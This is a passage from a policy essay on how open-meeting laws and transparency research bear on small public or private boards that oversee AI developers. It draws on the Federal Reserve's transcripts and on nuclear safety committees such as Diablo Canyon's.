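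Both boards have used their exceptions. In January 2021 all five members of the Surface Transportation Board met privately with ten staff for a briefing on the board's procedures, including its private discussions, according to the general counsel's record (Keats, 2021, *Meeting under Section 5, STB Reauthorization Act*). In November 2024 three members of the nuclear board discussed "various matters pending Board consideration", a description that gives outsiders very little information. The board's acting general counsel then summarized the key issues (Gilman, 2024, *Nonpublic Collaborative Discussion*).

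An exception like this would suit the two members with the worrying test result. They could talk that evening with a lawyer on the line and publish a summary two business days later, leaving out trade secrets and classified details. But they could not invite the outside experts who ran the test, because only members and employees may attend. A legislature creating an AI body might want to allow independent testers to attend but still exclude the company.

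These exceptions are more generous than the one an ACUS committee proposed in 1995. The committee suggested a trial of five to seven years in which members could meet privately if they published a detailed summary within five days. In return, agencies would have held regular public meetings where members could address what they had discussed, and stopped using written votes for important matters, which Congress did not ask either board to do.

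### State laws

A state that created its own AI safety body would apply its own open-meeting law. Some state laws are much stricter than the federal one, especially about serial meetings, in which a chain of private contacts connects enough members to form a quorum even though a quorum never gathers in one room.

| Law | Members needed | Talk that counts | Chains of private contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
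| Federal Sunshine Act | A quorum | Talk likely to produce firm positions on particular matters | No express ban |
| California's Bagley-Keene Act | A majority | Hearing, discussing or deliberating on any item within the body's remit | Illegal if they link a majority |
| Texas Open Meetings Act | A quorum | Any exchange on an issue within the body's remit | A crime if members knowingly link a quorum |
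| Florida's Sunshine Law | Any two | Any matter on which the body will foreseeably act | Illegal even between two members |

California's Bagley-Keene Act, which covers state boards and commissions, sets its threshold at a majority, the same as the usual federal quorum, but applies to more kinds of conversation. A majority that gathers just to hear about an item of business is holding a meeting, even if no one forms a firm position. Two members of a three-member California body therefore could not privately hold the general background discussion that the U.S. Senate wanted to protect, if it concerned the body's business.

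On a five-member body in California, any two members may discuss a test result. But if one of them then discusses it with a third, the discussion has reached three members, which is a majority. Once the first pair has talked, six of the nine other possible pairs include one of its members, and it would be illegal for any of those six pairs to discuss the result. Each member can therefore discuss a given question with at most one other, and at least one member can discuss it with nobody. On a seven-member body, two linked conversations are allowed because they reach only three members, and a majority is four.

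Florida's courts apply its open-meetings law to any two members of the same body, so even on a nine-member AI commission, no two members could privately discuss whether to halt a model. That removes one of the main legal reasons for choosing five seats over three, although a five-member body would still cope better with vacancies.

In Texas and Washington, D.C., the threshold for a meeting is a quorum, so board size matters as it does under the federal law. In a complaint about a commission with three voting members, the D.C. Board of Ethics and Government Accountability concluded that two members were enough to conduct public business and so could not discuss it privately.

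### Hard cases

Suppose two members of a three-member body share a car to an AI company's laboratory. Under the federal Act, they may talk about unrelated matters and, more carefully, the general state of AI safety testing. If one asks whether the latest test result is bad enough to stop the release, they have probably started a meeting. On a five-member federal body, two members could discuss that question. In California, two members of the three-member body could not discuss any of its business, and in Florida the size of the body would make no difference. These rules would not restrict two directors of Anthropic or OpenAI sharing a car.

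Suppose the two members visit the company's laboratory and watch the model answer questions about dangerous viruses. The demonstration is probably not a meeting under federal law, because the members are watching rather than deliberating and the Supreme Court regarded background information as harmless. It may also fail to be a meeting "of an agency", because the company organised it and controls what happens. A vivid demonstration might still shape both members' opinions more than an hour of discussion would. Oddly, then, the rule lets the company present its case to both members together in private but bars them from privately discussing afterwards whether they believe it. California law prevents the private joint presentation, because it treats a majority hearing a presentation about the body's business as a meeting, so the two would have to visit separately or invite the public.

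Email is harder to classify. ACUS declined in 2014 to judge whether federal members may discuss business by email, because no court had decided the question. The Act's final wording does not require members to be in the same room or to talk at the same time, so a rapid exchange in which two members of a three-member board settle their views could count as deliberations. But courts have allowed agencies to decide matters by exchanging written documents, and an email is a written document. California's law covers a series of communications "of any kind", so a group email in which a majority discuss a pending matter is illegal there.

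When a regulated firm asked the NCUA about meeting by email, the agency would not recommend a bylaw allowing it, partly because the model statute on which many states base their company law requires directors at a meeting to hear one another simultaneously. An email discussion among a private company's directors may therefore not count as a meeting at which they can make decisions, even though a similar discussion among members of a public body may be enough like a meeting to break open-meeting law. A public body can reduce the risk by having staff send the test result to every member and asking members to reply only to the staff.

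That precaution fails if the staff pass the replies on. Suppose an adviser learns from the first member that she wants to halt the model, tells the second member, and returns with his agreement. At the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, staff lawyers carried discussions of draft opinions between commissioners in much this way. The federal Act does not expressly ban go-betweens, although a critic could argue that the members were "jointly" conducting business outside a meeting. In California an adviser may brief members separately and answer their questions, but may not tell one member what another thinks if that would link a majority. Go-betweens also gain influence, because each member hears colleagues' reasons only as the adviser reports them. The same problem arises on a private board when the chair canvasses directors one by one, and no open-meeting law discourages the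 practice there.

Notation voting is the clearest of these cases under federal law. Staff send each member a proposal, and the members vote in writing, one after another, without meeting. An appeals court held in 1978 that the Act allows this, and another reached a similar result for a routine matter in 2018. Of 32 agencies surveyed for ACUS, 14 used notation voting for more than three quarters of their decisions. California, by contrast, generally requires members to act at a meeting.

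A federal body of three could receive a test result in the morning and vote 2–1 in writing that afternoon to halt the model, but no two members could discuss the decision by phone in between. By contrast, Delaware's default rules for private boards let directors talk freely but require a divided board to hold a meeting before it can decide.

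## How public meetings change what members say and decide

When two members of a three-member public body cannot discuss a worrying test result privately, their first full discussion of it takes place in a public meeting, in front of reporters and the company's lawyers. One member may find the result alarming but suspect that she has misunderstood the test. If she keeps that doubt to herself, the other two lack information they need. The directors of Anthropic and OpenAI can admit such doubts to one another in private, but then outsiders don't learn whether they took the result seriously.

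### Why an audience might help or hurt

Defenders of open meetings expect an audience to deter self-dealing. A commissioner who hopes to work for an AI company can do it a favour in a private phone call, but in an open meeting he has to give reasons that a reporter can check. Stating reasons aloud may also expose the weak ones, and people who dislike a decision may accept it more readily if they heard the argument for it.

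Economists also expect members to prepare more when meetings are public. In Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, people's future jobs depend on how able they look, so they work harder when outsiders can judge their work more precisely. Hansen, McMahon and Prat call this the discipline effect in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). The effect should be strongest for newcomers, because outsiders have already formed an opinion of members with long records.

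The same wish to look competent can make members less candid. A member who is unsure of her ability has a reason to side with her colleagues, because being wrong alone would look bad. A member who knows his information is poor may instead take a surprising position to seem clever. In these models, an audience strengthens either tendency.

#### Seeing the vote or seeing how it turned out

The economist Andrea Prat showed in 2005 that the effect of transparency depends on what outsiders can see. An expert gains by being right if outsiders eventually learn the consequences of her decision, but if they see only the decision, she gains by doing what people expect an able expert to do, even when her own evidence favors a different choice.

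Suppose six AI models in ten are safe. Half of all experts always read a safety test correctly, the other half read it correctly 70% of the time, and nobody, including the experts, knows who is in which half. A board member reads a test as showing danger. There is a 79% chance she is right, so she should vote to halt the release. But the best experts find danger in 40% of models, while the others find it in 46%, because their false alarms outnumber the dangers they miss. If outsiders see only her vote and assume it is honest, they will think there is a 47% chance she is one of the best experts if she votes to halt, and a 53% chance if she votes to release. To protect her reputation, she should vote to release whatever the test shows.

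Now suppose that outsiders also learn whether each released model was dangerous, and that her vote decides whether this one is released. If she votes to release and the model is safe, they put the chance that she is one of the best members at 59%. If it is dangerous, they know she is not one of the best. She believes the model is probably dangerous, so she expects them to put that chance at 12% on average if she votes to release, against 47% if she votes to halt. Voting honestly is now best for her reputation, even though nobody finds out whether a halted model was safe. Tracking what happens to released models could therefore make public votes more honest, but only if people notice the harm and can trace it to the model while the member still cares about her reputation.

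#### How the voting rule changes the effect of secrecy

In a 2007 article, the economist Gilat Levy studied committees whose members know how good their own judgement is. She found that when outsiders see only the outcome, members lean towards whichever option the voting rule favours. If a change needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often than they would in public. Under some voting rules, however, a committee that votes in secret can decide better than one that votes in public.

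The voting rule also affects how much an outcome reveals about each member's vote. Suppose the three members of a safety body vote in secret, each equally likely to choose release or a halt, and the body announces a release. If a halt needs all three votes, the chance that a particular member voted for release is 57%. If a simple majority decides, it is 75%. If any one member can halt a release, it is 100%, because all three must have voted for it. A member who secretly wanted to help the company would be hardest to identify under the rule that needs three votes to halt.

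Members can also avoid the audience. Economists have predicted that if a committee must publish word-for-word transcripts, its members will hold informal meetings beforehand and do their real arguing there. The formal meeting would then show less disagreement than there is among the members.

### What commissioners did under the Sunshine Act

The federal Sunshine Act took effect in March 1977, and some early reports were encouraging. In a statement from the SEC (1977), which regulates the American stock market, a commissioner reported that the agency had held 150 meetings since then, 60 of them open. He thought the open meetings had helped both the commission and the public, because observers had often praised the depth of discussion and the attention to opposing views.

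A former staff member of the Federal Communications Commission, writing for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, also remembers real debate in public. He recalls that the commission met almost every week under Charles Ferris, its chairman in the late 1970s. It once spent four and a half hours on a single decision about computer services, with commissioners questioning the staff and adjusting the decision as they went. He thinks collegiality depends on the chairman. Two favourable recollections are thin evidence, but they show that some commissioners could deliberate in front of an audience.

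#### The 1984 recommendation

ACUS had become more pessimistic by the time of *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984), which concluded that one of the clearest effects of the Act was to make decisions less collegial. Members had become reluctant to discuss some important matters in meetings. At some agencies they had turned to one-to-one conversations, messages carried by staff, memos and notation voting. ACUS thought this weakened the members as a group and strengthened the staff and the chair. Congress had expected members to get used to the audience, but ACUS found that they had not.

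Members of the public also complained that agencies closed meetings on legal technicalities, and that the open ones were impossible to follow without the documents being discussed. A public meeting about an AI model would have the same problem if the commissioners discussed "the third evaluation" and only they and the company had a copy.

The recommendation followed a study for ACUS by David Welborn, William Lyons and Larry Thomas. ACUS gave no counts of private conversations or written votes in the recommendation, and it admitted that there was no generally accepted way to measure the quality of agency decisions under the Act. It therefore had a case that members talked to each other less, but a much weaker case that they made bad decisions.

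ACUS suggested letting members discuss the broad outlines of policy and priorities in closed meetings, if the discussions were preliminary or the matter would come up in public before final action. Such a rule would let an AI commission talk privately about which dangers to test for first, but it would probably not cover discussion of a particular model's test result.

#### The 1995 committee and the press

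Steven Wallman, an SEC commissioner, reopened the question in 1995 when he and members of other agencies asked ACUS to review the Sunshine Act. They complained that it discouraged "open and creative discussion" and led commissioners to communicate through memos and staff. Hernandez, in *Revamping Of Federal Sunshine Act Halted*, reports that ACUS set up a special committee, which met commissioners and journalists in a series of open meetings and held a public hearing that September. The committee's evidence was therefore mostly testimony from people with a stake in the outcome.

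Press organisations opposed any loosening of the Act. Lucy Dalglish of the Society of Professional Journalists urged the committee not to change the law to suit officials it offended or intimidated. William Ketter, president of the American Society of Newspaper Editors, conceded that the accountability the Act was meant to bring might still be "more aspiration than reality", but thought it worth pursuing without compromise. Reginald Stuart, a former president of the journalists' society, said the law was sound and officials simply did not want to respect it.

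The committee was not persuaded. It proposed the trial described earlier, of private meetings with published summaries, but Congress withdrew ACUS's funding before the full conference could consider it.

The committee's chairman, the lawyer Randolph May, later told a House subcommittee why members avoid deliberating in public. According to Government Technology's *Dodging the Sunshine*, he said they fear unsettling markets with half-formed views, embarrassing a colleague, or giving an opponent material for a lawsuit. When someone argues the other side to test an idea, the press may also take it as their real opinion. These fears would be reasonable on an AI commission. If a commissioner wondered aloud whether a new Anthropic model could help someone build a weapon, the company's share price might fall before anyone answered the question.

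May argued that private meetings with summaries would tell the public more than it learned under the existing law. When staff negotiate for their commissioners, or members talk in pairs, outsiders don't know that anyone is discussing the matter. Harry Hammitt, who edited a newsletter on open government, replied in the same article that commissioners are accomplished people who should be able to argue in front of others. He pointed out that universities do not teach students one at a time just to spare them the embarrassment of asking a foolish question in class.

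According to the Cato Institute article, the press representatives did not dispute that members were reluctant to discuss substance in public. They thought members should change their behavior, while the committee wanted to change the law. The press's remedy looks weak because members had already had 18 years to adapt. But the committee had no evidence that members would make better decisions in private, and its proposed trial could have provided some.

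#### The 2014 study

ACUS reopened in 2010 and returned to the subject in *The Government in the Sunshine Act in the 21st Century* (Bull, 2014), a study by one of its lawyers. Bull drew on surveys by Bernard Bell, a law professor at Rutgers. Rutgers had announced that Bell would ask agencies about written votes and closed briefings, and interview commissioners, journalists' organisations and public interest groups.

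Officials had many of the same complaints as in 1984 and 1995 but said they could generally get their work done. ACUS's March 2014 draft, *Government in the Sunshine Act in the 21st Century*, added that they saw no need to change the statute, but ACUS left this out of the final recommendation. Their assessment was milder than that of Wallman and his colleagues. The problem may have been exaggerated, or agencies may have become so used to working around the Act that it no longer troubled them.

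The survey found heavy use of notation voting, which fits the second explanation. According to a guide from ACUS, nothing in the Act stops an agency from doing all its business this way. Advocates of transparency told Bull that relying heavily on written votes undermines the spirit of the law. However, the survey counted matters without measuring their importance, so an agency that voted in writing on a hundred routine licences could still have debated its three hardest decisions in public.

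The draft also asked agencies to describe any substantive business that members had conducted through a series of one-to-one meetings. The final version asked only for summaries of closed meetings and written votes, so the public would learn the result of a vote but not that members had arranged it in one-to-one meetings. ACUS said it was still interested in the 1995 trial, ideally at several agencies, because it would show whether private meetings restored collegiality.

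### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Better evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time. The meetings are closed, but in 1993 the members unexpectedly learned that outsiders would eventually read what they said.

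Staff had recorded meetings of the Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that nothing from the recordings was kept. In October 1993, as Congress pressed the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this to new meetings. From November 1993, members could assume that the public would eventually read what they said. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had warned Congress that publication would replace real debate with "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

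Economists have treated the change as a natural experiment because it came from outside and surprised the people it affected. But it only shows the effect of publishing a closed meeting after a delay, which is a milder form of openness than having an audience in the room.

#### Less disagreement

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared what members said before and after the change. For 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, all under Greenspan, they recorded whether each member's stated view differed from the chairman's proposal. They looked at the discussion because formal votes hide most disagreement. Between 1970 and 2008, members' stated preferences differed from the final decision 22% of the time, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents.

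Members disagreed with Greenspan less often once they knew that the transcripts would become public. In a summary of their research on VoxEU, Meade and Stasavage wrote that members often interrupted one another and spoke off the cuff before 1993, and that prepared statements became more common afterwards. The main weakness of their comparison is that the economy also changed. If the right interest rate was more obvious in 1996 than in 1990, members would have disagreed less anyway.

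#### More preparation

Hansen and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing newer and experienced members at the same meetings. If reputation drives the change, newer members should react more strongly, while the state of the economy affects everyone alike. They analysed 149 meetings from 1987 to 2006 with software that sorts words into topics and measures how much time each speaker gives to each topic.

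Members begin each meeting by discussing the economy, after several weeks of preparation. Once publication began, less experienced members used more figures and covered a wider range of topics in this discussion than their colleagues did, which suggests they had prepared more. Later in the meeting, Greenspan would state his preferred policy and the others would react. In this part, the newer members interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language after publication began, as the conformity theory predicts.

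To compare the gain from preparation with the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others discussed later. Newer members' influence grew after 1993, particularly over Greenspan, so their remarks probably became more informative. The researchers conclude that the gain was at least as large as the loss. But influence is an indirect measure of how informative a remark is, since a committee can also take up a colleague's mistaken idea.

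An AI oversight body could have members publish their written assessments of a test result, which would reward preparation, and then discuss in private what to do about it. This might keep the benefit of openness while avoiding some of its drawbacks. Nobody has tested this split directly, and a public body might need an exception to the open-meeting law for the private discussion.

#### Better recommendations on average

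*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) is the strongest recent study. It covers 5,570 recommendations from 102 members in 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It confirms that disagreement with the chairman fell after 1993, by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among regional presidents. Governors had disagreed 29% of the time when they believed the discussions were secret.

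Iaryczower and colleagues estimated whether members recommended the right policy more or less often under transparency, where outsiders see each member's recommendation, than under secrecy, where outsiders see only the committee's decision. In their model, some members are experts who know whether the economy needs higher or lower interest rates. The others have imperfect information, a bias towards one policy, and a wish to look like experts. The researchers estimated each member's bias, competence and concern for reputation from the data, then calculated how the same people would have behaved under the other regime.

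Transparency raised the overall chance of a correct recommendation. Its main effect was to make members suppress their biases so that they would look competent and impartial, and this gain generally outweighed the distortions. A fall in dissent can therefore be an improvement if the dissenters wanted higher interest rates whatever the evidence. On an AI commission, publicity might similarly restrain a member who opposes every release, or one who never finds a model dangerous.

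These results depend on the model, because nobody can observe which interest rate would have been right. They also average over two kinds of error, which Iaryczower and colleagues treat as equally bad. Transparency helped in recessions and hurt in booms, and recessions were more common in the data. An AI safety body would probably not weigh the two errors equally, so it would need to know which one publicity makes more likely, and the interest-rate data can't show that.

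Publicity also led the regional presidents to pay more attention to their own districts. Their recommendations responded clearly to local unemployment only under transparency. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that errors increase under transparency, but not under secrecy, when regional conditions differ more. If a legislature reserved seats on an AI commission for industry, labour and consumer groups, members might likewise speak more for their own groups in public than in private.

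#### Talk before the meeting

Publishing transcripts did not stop members from talking before meetings. Laurence Meyer, who joined the Federal Reserve Board in 1996, recalled that the chairman visited each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain his view of the economy and which way he was leaning. The seven governors could talk in pairs without forming a quorum of their board. These conversations might have moved the real argument out of the transcripts and made it look as if members had stopped disagreeing.

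To test whether private talks explained their main findings, Hansen and colleagues left out the governors, who work in the same buildings in Washington, and looked only at the regional presidents. The results became stronger, which makes that explanation unlikely, although the presidents could still have talked by telephone.

### Experiments on committees and legislators

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018) reports a laboratory experiment by Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes that varied only the degree of openness. Members of small committees received private information of varying accuracy, talked, and then voted. Each member had an incentive to look well informed. When outsiders could observe them, members pooled their information less well in both discussion and voting, although they revealed more than theory predicted. The experiment supports the conformity effect,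 but it could not show much of the discipline effect because participants did not have weeks to prepare.

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran describe an experiment in Vietnam's National Assembly, where delegates question government ministers in public sessions. An online newspaper published profiles of randomly chosen delegates, showing what they had asked. On average, this did not change how delegates behaved. But profiled delegates from provinces where many people used the internet took less part in later sessions and were less likely to return to the assembly.

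Vietnam's single ruling party controls who can stand for election, so delegates had reason to worry about embarrassing it. The result should not carry over directly to an American commission, but it does suggest asking who controls the members' careers. Publicity can encourage a member to challenge a company if voters or fellow scientists will reward her for it. If a president who favours the company decides on her reappointment, publicity also lets that president see which member has been difficult.

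### What changes with two or three members

None of these researchers compared large bodies with small ones, and the Federal Reserve evidence comes from a committee of 19. The conclusions below about bodies of two or three members are inferred from the theory and simple arithmetic.

The main difference is that members of a small body are less able to hide how they voted, even in a secret ballot. The table assumes a simple majority rule, with every seat full and each member equally likely to vote either way. It shows the probability that a particular member voted for the announced outcome, the probability of correctly guessing who cast a lone dissenting vote, and the number of pairs of members who may discuss the decision privately beforehand under the federal Act.

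| Seats | Member voted for the outcome | Correct guess at a lone dissenter | Pairs who may talk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 33% | 0 |
| 5 | 69% | 20% | 10 |
| 7 | 66% | 14% | 21 |
| 9 | 64% | 11% | 36 |

Secret votes and summaries that leave out names hide members' views less well on a body of three than on a body of nine. If a nine-member body reports that "one member doubted the test", the company would have to guess who it was. With three members, the company's staff could probably work it out from the questions members had asked them.

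The federal Act also prevents members of a three-member commission from trying out arguments on each other in private if the conversation is about a particular decision. May made the same point about small agencies in his testimony. On a five-member commission, a member can try out an argument on one colleague. At the Federal Reserve, a governor could hear the chairman's reasoning in his office, raise a weak objection, and bring a better one to the meeting. A member of a three-member commission who is afraid of looking foolish can only raise an untested argument in public, pass it through staff, or keep quiet.

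This suggests that very small public bodies will rely more on staff and written votes than larger ones do. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, where staff lawyers came to discuss draft opinions in the commissioners' place, fits that prediction. But it is only one agency, and its work resembles a court's. A better test would be to count the written votes and dissents at the Surface Transportation Board before and after it gained members, since its subject matter stayed much the same.

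When a three-member board votes in writing, one member after another, the first two can settle the matter before the third has responded. If the second voter can see the first vote, she may also copy it. Economists' models of herding predict that advisers who are unsure of their ability will follow whoever spoke before them. A member who spotted a flaw in the company's test might object only after the decision was final. Collecting all the votes at once, each with written reasons, and allowing any member to force a meeting would reduce this risk.

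Public meetings probably also do less to improve members' preparation on small boards. On a three-member board, each vote is more likely to be decisive, so members already have a strong reason to read the file. On a nine-member board, a member can more easily leave the reading to others, so the prospect of having to speak in public could improve preparation more. If so, open meetings would help larger boards more and harm them less, although nobody has measured this.

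Members' experience matters as well as the board's size. In career-concerns models, people with a short record react most strongly to an audience, and most members of a newly created AI commission would be new to judging AI systems. Members appointed near the end of distinguished careers might be less anxious to impress, but the same models predict that they would also feel less pressure to prepare.

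Private AI boards meet without the public, but their directors may still have to speak in front of management. Two of Anthropic's seven co-founders sit on its board, so they can hear which directors doubt a model, and so can any managers who present the results. On its two-member safety and risk committee, a majority requires both members, so anyone who learns that the committee approved a release knows how each member voted. A director who wants to stay on good terms with management may therefore hesitate to express a doubt there, much as a commissioner might in front of reporters. Directors can reduce this pressure by discussing the results without executives for part of the meeting, and no open-meeting law prevents this.

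## Safety committees at nuclear plants and biological laboratories

The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, which has met in California since 1990, is much like the three-member body in the example. Its three experts monitor one private company's nuclear plant, and a discussion of committee business between any two of them counts as a public meeting. Two other kinds of American body do comparable work with more members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews the government's nuclear weapons sites, has five seats. Institutional biosafety committees, which approve genetic engineering experiments at the universities and companies where the work takes place, have at least five members each.

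### Three experts at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), an investor-owned utility, runs the two reactors at Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear power plant. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's utilities, created the plant's safety committee in 1988 as part of a settlement over what PG&E could charge for the plant's electricity, according to a 2007 CPUC decision. Section 712.1 of the California Public Utilities Code now keeps the committee in existence until the plant has closed and all its spent fuel is in dry storage.

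The Governor, the Attorney General and the chair of the state's Energy Commission each appoint one member for a staggered three-year term. Dividing the appointments should make the committee harder to control, but only the Attorney General holds office independently of the Governor. The Governor chooses both the chair of the Energy Commission and the president of the CPUC, who draws up the list of candidates for every seat.

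The committee's members have served for many years. Per Peterson, Robert Budnitz and Peter Lam served together from 2009 until Lam left in 2024, according to CPUC records and urlscan's copy of the committee's home page. The Attorney General made no appointment to Budnitz's seat in 2013, so he continued to serve, as the rules allow, until Attorney General Kamala Harris reappointed him in 2016. By contrast, Anthropic's Trust has had nine trustees in just over three years.

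Long service also makes outsiders suspicious. CPUC's *Resolution E-5399* (2025) records two objections to reappointing Budnitz, citing his behavior at a public meeting and an appearance of bias. Several groups critical of the plant supported Michael Quinn, a nuclear consultant, for that seat and again in 2026 for Peterson's. According to CPUC's *Resolution E-5460* (2026), Quinn was the only applicant to replace Peterson, so the shortlist had two names. If a long-established committee in an industry with many experienced engineers attracts only one challenger, a new AI committee could struggle to fill even three seats.

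#### Conflicts of interest

PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee Third Restatement Charter and Compensation Letter* (2023) excludes from the committee anyone who received $500 or more in income or gifts from PG&E in the year before first taking a seat, or who holds $2,000 or more of its shares at that point. It also excludes anyone who has supported or opposed PG&E as a witness or party in licensing or CPUC proceedings about the plant. This last rule keeps out partisans, including some of the people who know most about the plant's faults.

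The rules do not exclude people who work for other nuclear companies. Peterson is part-time chief nuclear officer at Kairos Power, which is developing a different kind of reactor, and the CPUC found no conflict. An AI committee with the same rules could appoint a researcher from a rival developer. She would own no shares in the company under review, but her employer might benefit if that company's model were delayed.

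#### Who pays

PG&E pays for the committee's ordinary work and recovers the money from its customers. The budget was $673,077 in 1996 and grows by 1.5% a year, which brought it to about $1,006,000 in 2023. American consumer prices nearly doubled over that period, so the budget bought roughly a quarter less in 2023 than in 1996. In 2022 the legislature allowed the plant to stay open longer and gave the committee extra work. The committee soon warned that it could run short of money in the third quarter of 2023. The CPUC then let it charge the extra work to a separate account. Most of its money now comes from a charge on customers of PG&E and other electricity suppliers.

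Members of the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee receive $10,800 a year, plus $270 an hour for meetings and for other work beyond 40 hours a year. PG&E proposes their pay after comparing it with what the company pays its own consultants and the outside members of a committee that manages its decommissioning fund. In *Decision Addressing Funding for the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee* (2023), Ehren Seybert, the CPUC judge handling the case, rejected one group's request to raise the hourly rate to $315 because all three members had repeatedly sought reappointment at the existing rate. He also rejected a proposal to have someone other than PG&E review the pay, reasoning that the public could check the company's comparisons and that the CPUC makes the final decision. These checks would be absent if an AI developer set its overseers' pay privately.

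### How the three members work

The charter gives the committee the right to regular reports on emergency reactor shutdowns, radiation exposure, unplanned outages and other safety matters. Members may also inspect the site and, after giving notice, return to investigate a particular issue. PG&E must make sure its employees and contractors cooperate. These rights resemble a company director's right to inspect the books. The committee can also hire its own experts.

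The charter requires the committee to record and broadcast its meetings and to follow the Bagley-Keene Act, California's open-meeting law, which bars two of the three members from even listening to a briefing together in private. The charter lists these duties under public outreach, a function that dates from a 2004 settlement. No open-meeting law covers the trustees of Anthropic's Trust or the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but their own rules could commit them to public meetings on chosen subjects, as this charter does.

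The charter does not limit how many members may join a plant visit. In practice, one member goes with consultants. Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter's *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP* (2023) describes three days of inquiries in March 2023, in which Budnitz and two consultants covered twelve subjects. If a second member had joined them, PG&E's engineers would have briefed a majority of the committee in private.

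The visiting team writes a report with its conclusions and any recommendations. The other two committee members can read a draft on their own, but they cannot discuss it with the member who made the visit, or with each other, until they meet in public. The consultants can brief all three members separately but may not carry opinions between them. After considering and approving the report, the committee sends it to PG&E and includes it in the annual report.

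The committee usually holds three public meetings a year, each lasting about a day and a half, so its members have about four and a half days a year in which they can lawfully discuss their work together. Matters have to wait for these meetings. For example, a consultant was to present the findings of a December 2025 visit at a meeting in February 2026, according to *A public meeting in Avila Beach will focus on Diablo Canyon*, a report by the local radio station KCBX.

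#### What a visit finds

The March 2023 report shows what access to a company's staff can produce. In September 2022, the plant had rehearsed its response to a radioactive release. PG&E's own critique showed that the control-room crew had misread a step in the emergency procedure and fed water to a ruptured steam generator for about a minute. Staff were supposed to estimate the radiation dose to the public within 15 minutes of having the necessary readings. They produced their first estimate about 90 minutes after the first signs of a release, partly because someone had entered the wrong data.

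The team judged that PG&E's critique was thorough and that the company had corrected the weaknesses, so it made no recommendations. That may have been right, since the crew repeated a similar exercise later that week. But the team was reviewing the company's own account of its mistakes. Budnitz's two colleagues could ask him only in public whether a 90-minute delay deserved a recommendation.

Written reports also help the committee recall its earlier conclusions. In 2013 it considered a plan to replace Eagle 21, part of the system that shuts the reactors down automatically, and called the replacement prudent. PG&E dropped the plan when it expected to close the plant in 2025. By 2023 the plant was likely to stay open, but the supplier was making spare parts again and the replacement would have been the first of its kind, so PG&E kept the old system. The 2023 team set out the earlier conclusion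 alongside the new one and accepted the change of plan. An AI committee could use its past reports in the same way to notice when a developer drops a safeguard it had promised.

#### What the public adds

Robert Rathie, the committee's lawyer, told KCBX that many of the matters it investigates came from people who attended its meetings. The agendas support his account. Peter Bird wrote to the committee on 16 May 2024 with technical concerns about earthquakes and presented them at its public meeting on 21 June. PG&E's evaluation of them was on the agenda for October.

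Members can also be slow to settle an argument in public. Agendas posted by Mothers for Peace (2024), a local group that opposes the plant, show that the committee was due to consider in June whether to endorse Mark Kirk's studies of the Unit 1 reactor vessel, which radiation gradually makes more brittle. The studies were on the agenda again in October. Members of the public had disputed them, and Kirk had replied in writing. Three members who could talk freely might have reached a view in a week, though the critics would have had less chance to influence it.

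The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) arranged for its inspectors to answer residents' questions during one of the committee's meetings. The committee's visiting teams also talk privately to the inspector stationed at the plant, which gives them some information that does not come from PG&E.

### Advice without orders

The committee has no authority over the plant or PG&E's staff. It sends its annual report to PG&E, which must reply in writing within 45 days. The report and reply then go to the CPUC, the Governor, the Attorney General and the Energy Commission. Any of them may ask the NRC to make PG&E adopt a recommendation, and PG&E may oppose the request. Since 2022 the committee has also had to send its reports to the NRC and the state legislature.

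The reporting process is slow even when nobody objects. The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee's *Thirty-Second Annual Report on the Safety of Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* (2022) covered the year ending in June 2022. Members adopted it at a public meeting in late September, and their lawyer sent it to the NRC on 26 December.

The committee has to rely on the NRC because federal law gives that agency sole authority over nuclear safety, as the CPUC accepted in its 2007 decision. A state can still decide whether to pay for the plant. The 2022 law required the CPUC to review the committee's reports when judging whether earthquake upgrades or postponed maintenance would cost too much, so a critical report could have helped to close the plant. Yet in 2023 a CPUC judge refused to let the committee become a party to the case about extending the plant's life.

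Local opponents of the plant asked the CPUC to disband the committee in the early 1990s because they thought it ineffective, and PG&E proposed eliminating it in the application that led to the 2004 settlement. The CPUC kept it both times. This suggests that the committee is neither controlled by PG&E nor hostile to it, though it is also easy to keep a committee that has no power to stop anything.

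### A five-seat board for weapons sites

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, the same year as the Diablo Canyon committee. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one political party. Like that committee, the board makes recommendations. The Secretary of Energy must accept or reject each one in writing, normally within 45 days. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also takes the matter to the president. Neither the board nor its staff can shut a site down.

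The board's five seats and quorum of three allow any two members to discuss a pending recommendation in private, but do not ensure that members who distrust one another will do so. In 2017 the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, revealed that the board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, had privately proposed to the White House that the board be abolished. The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government agencies, reviewed the board in 2018 and found that a lack of collegiality among members was harming its work. Congress later gave the board its exception for private discussions among a majority.

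In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that narrowed the board's access to sites and documents. Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal right to both. A private AI developer could also try to restrict access, as the department did despite its duty to cooperate, and an overseer without legal rights of access would have nobody to appeal to.

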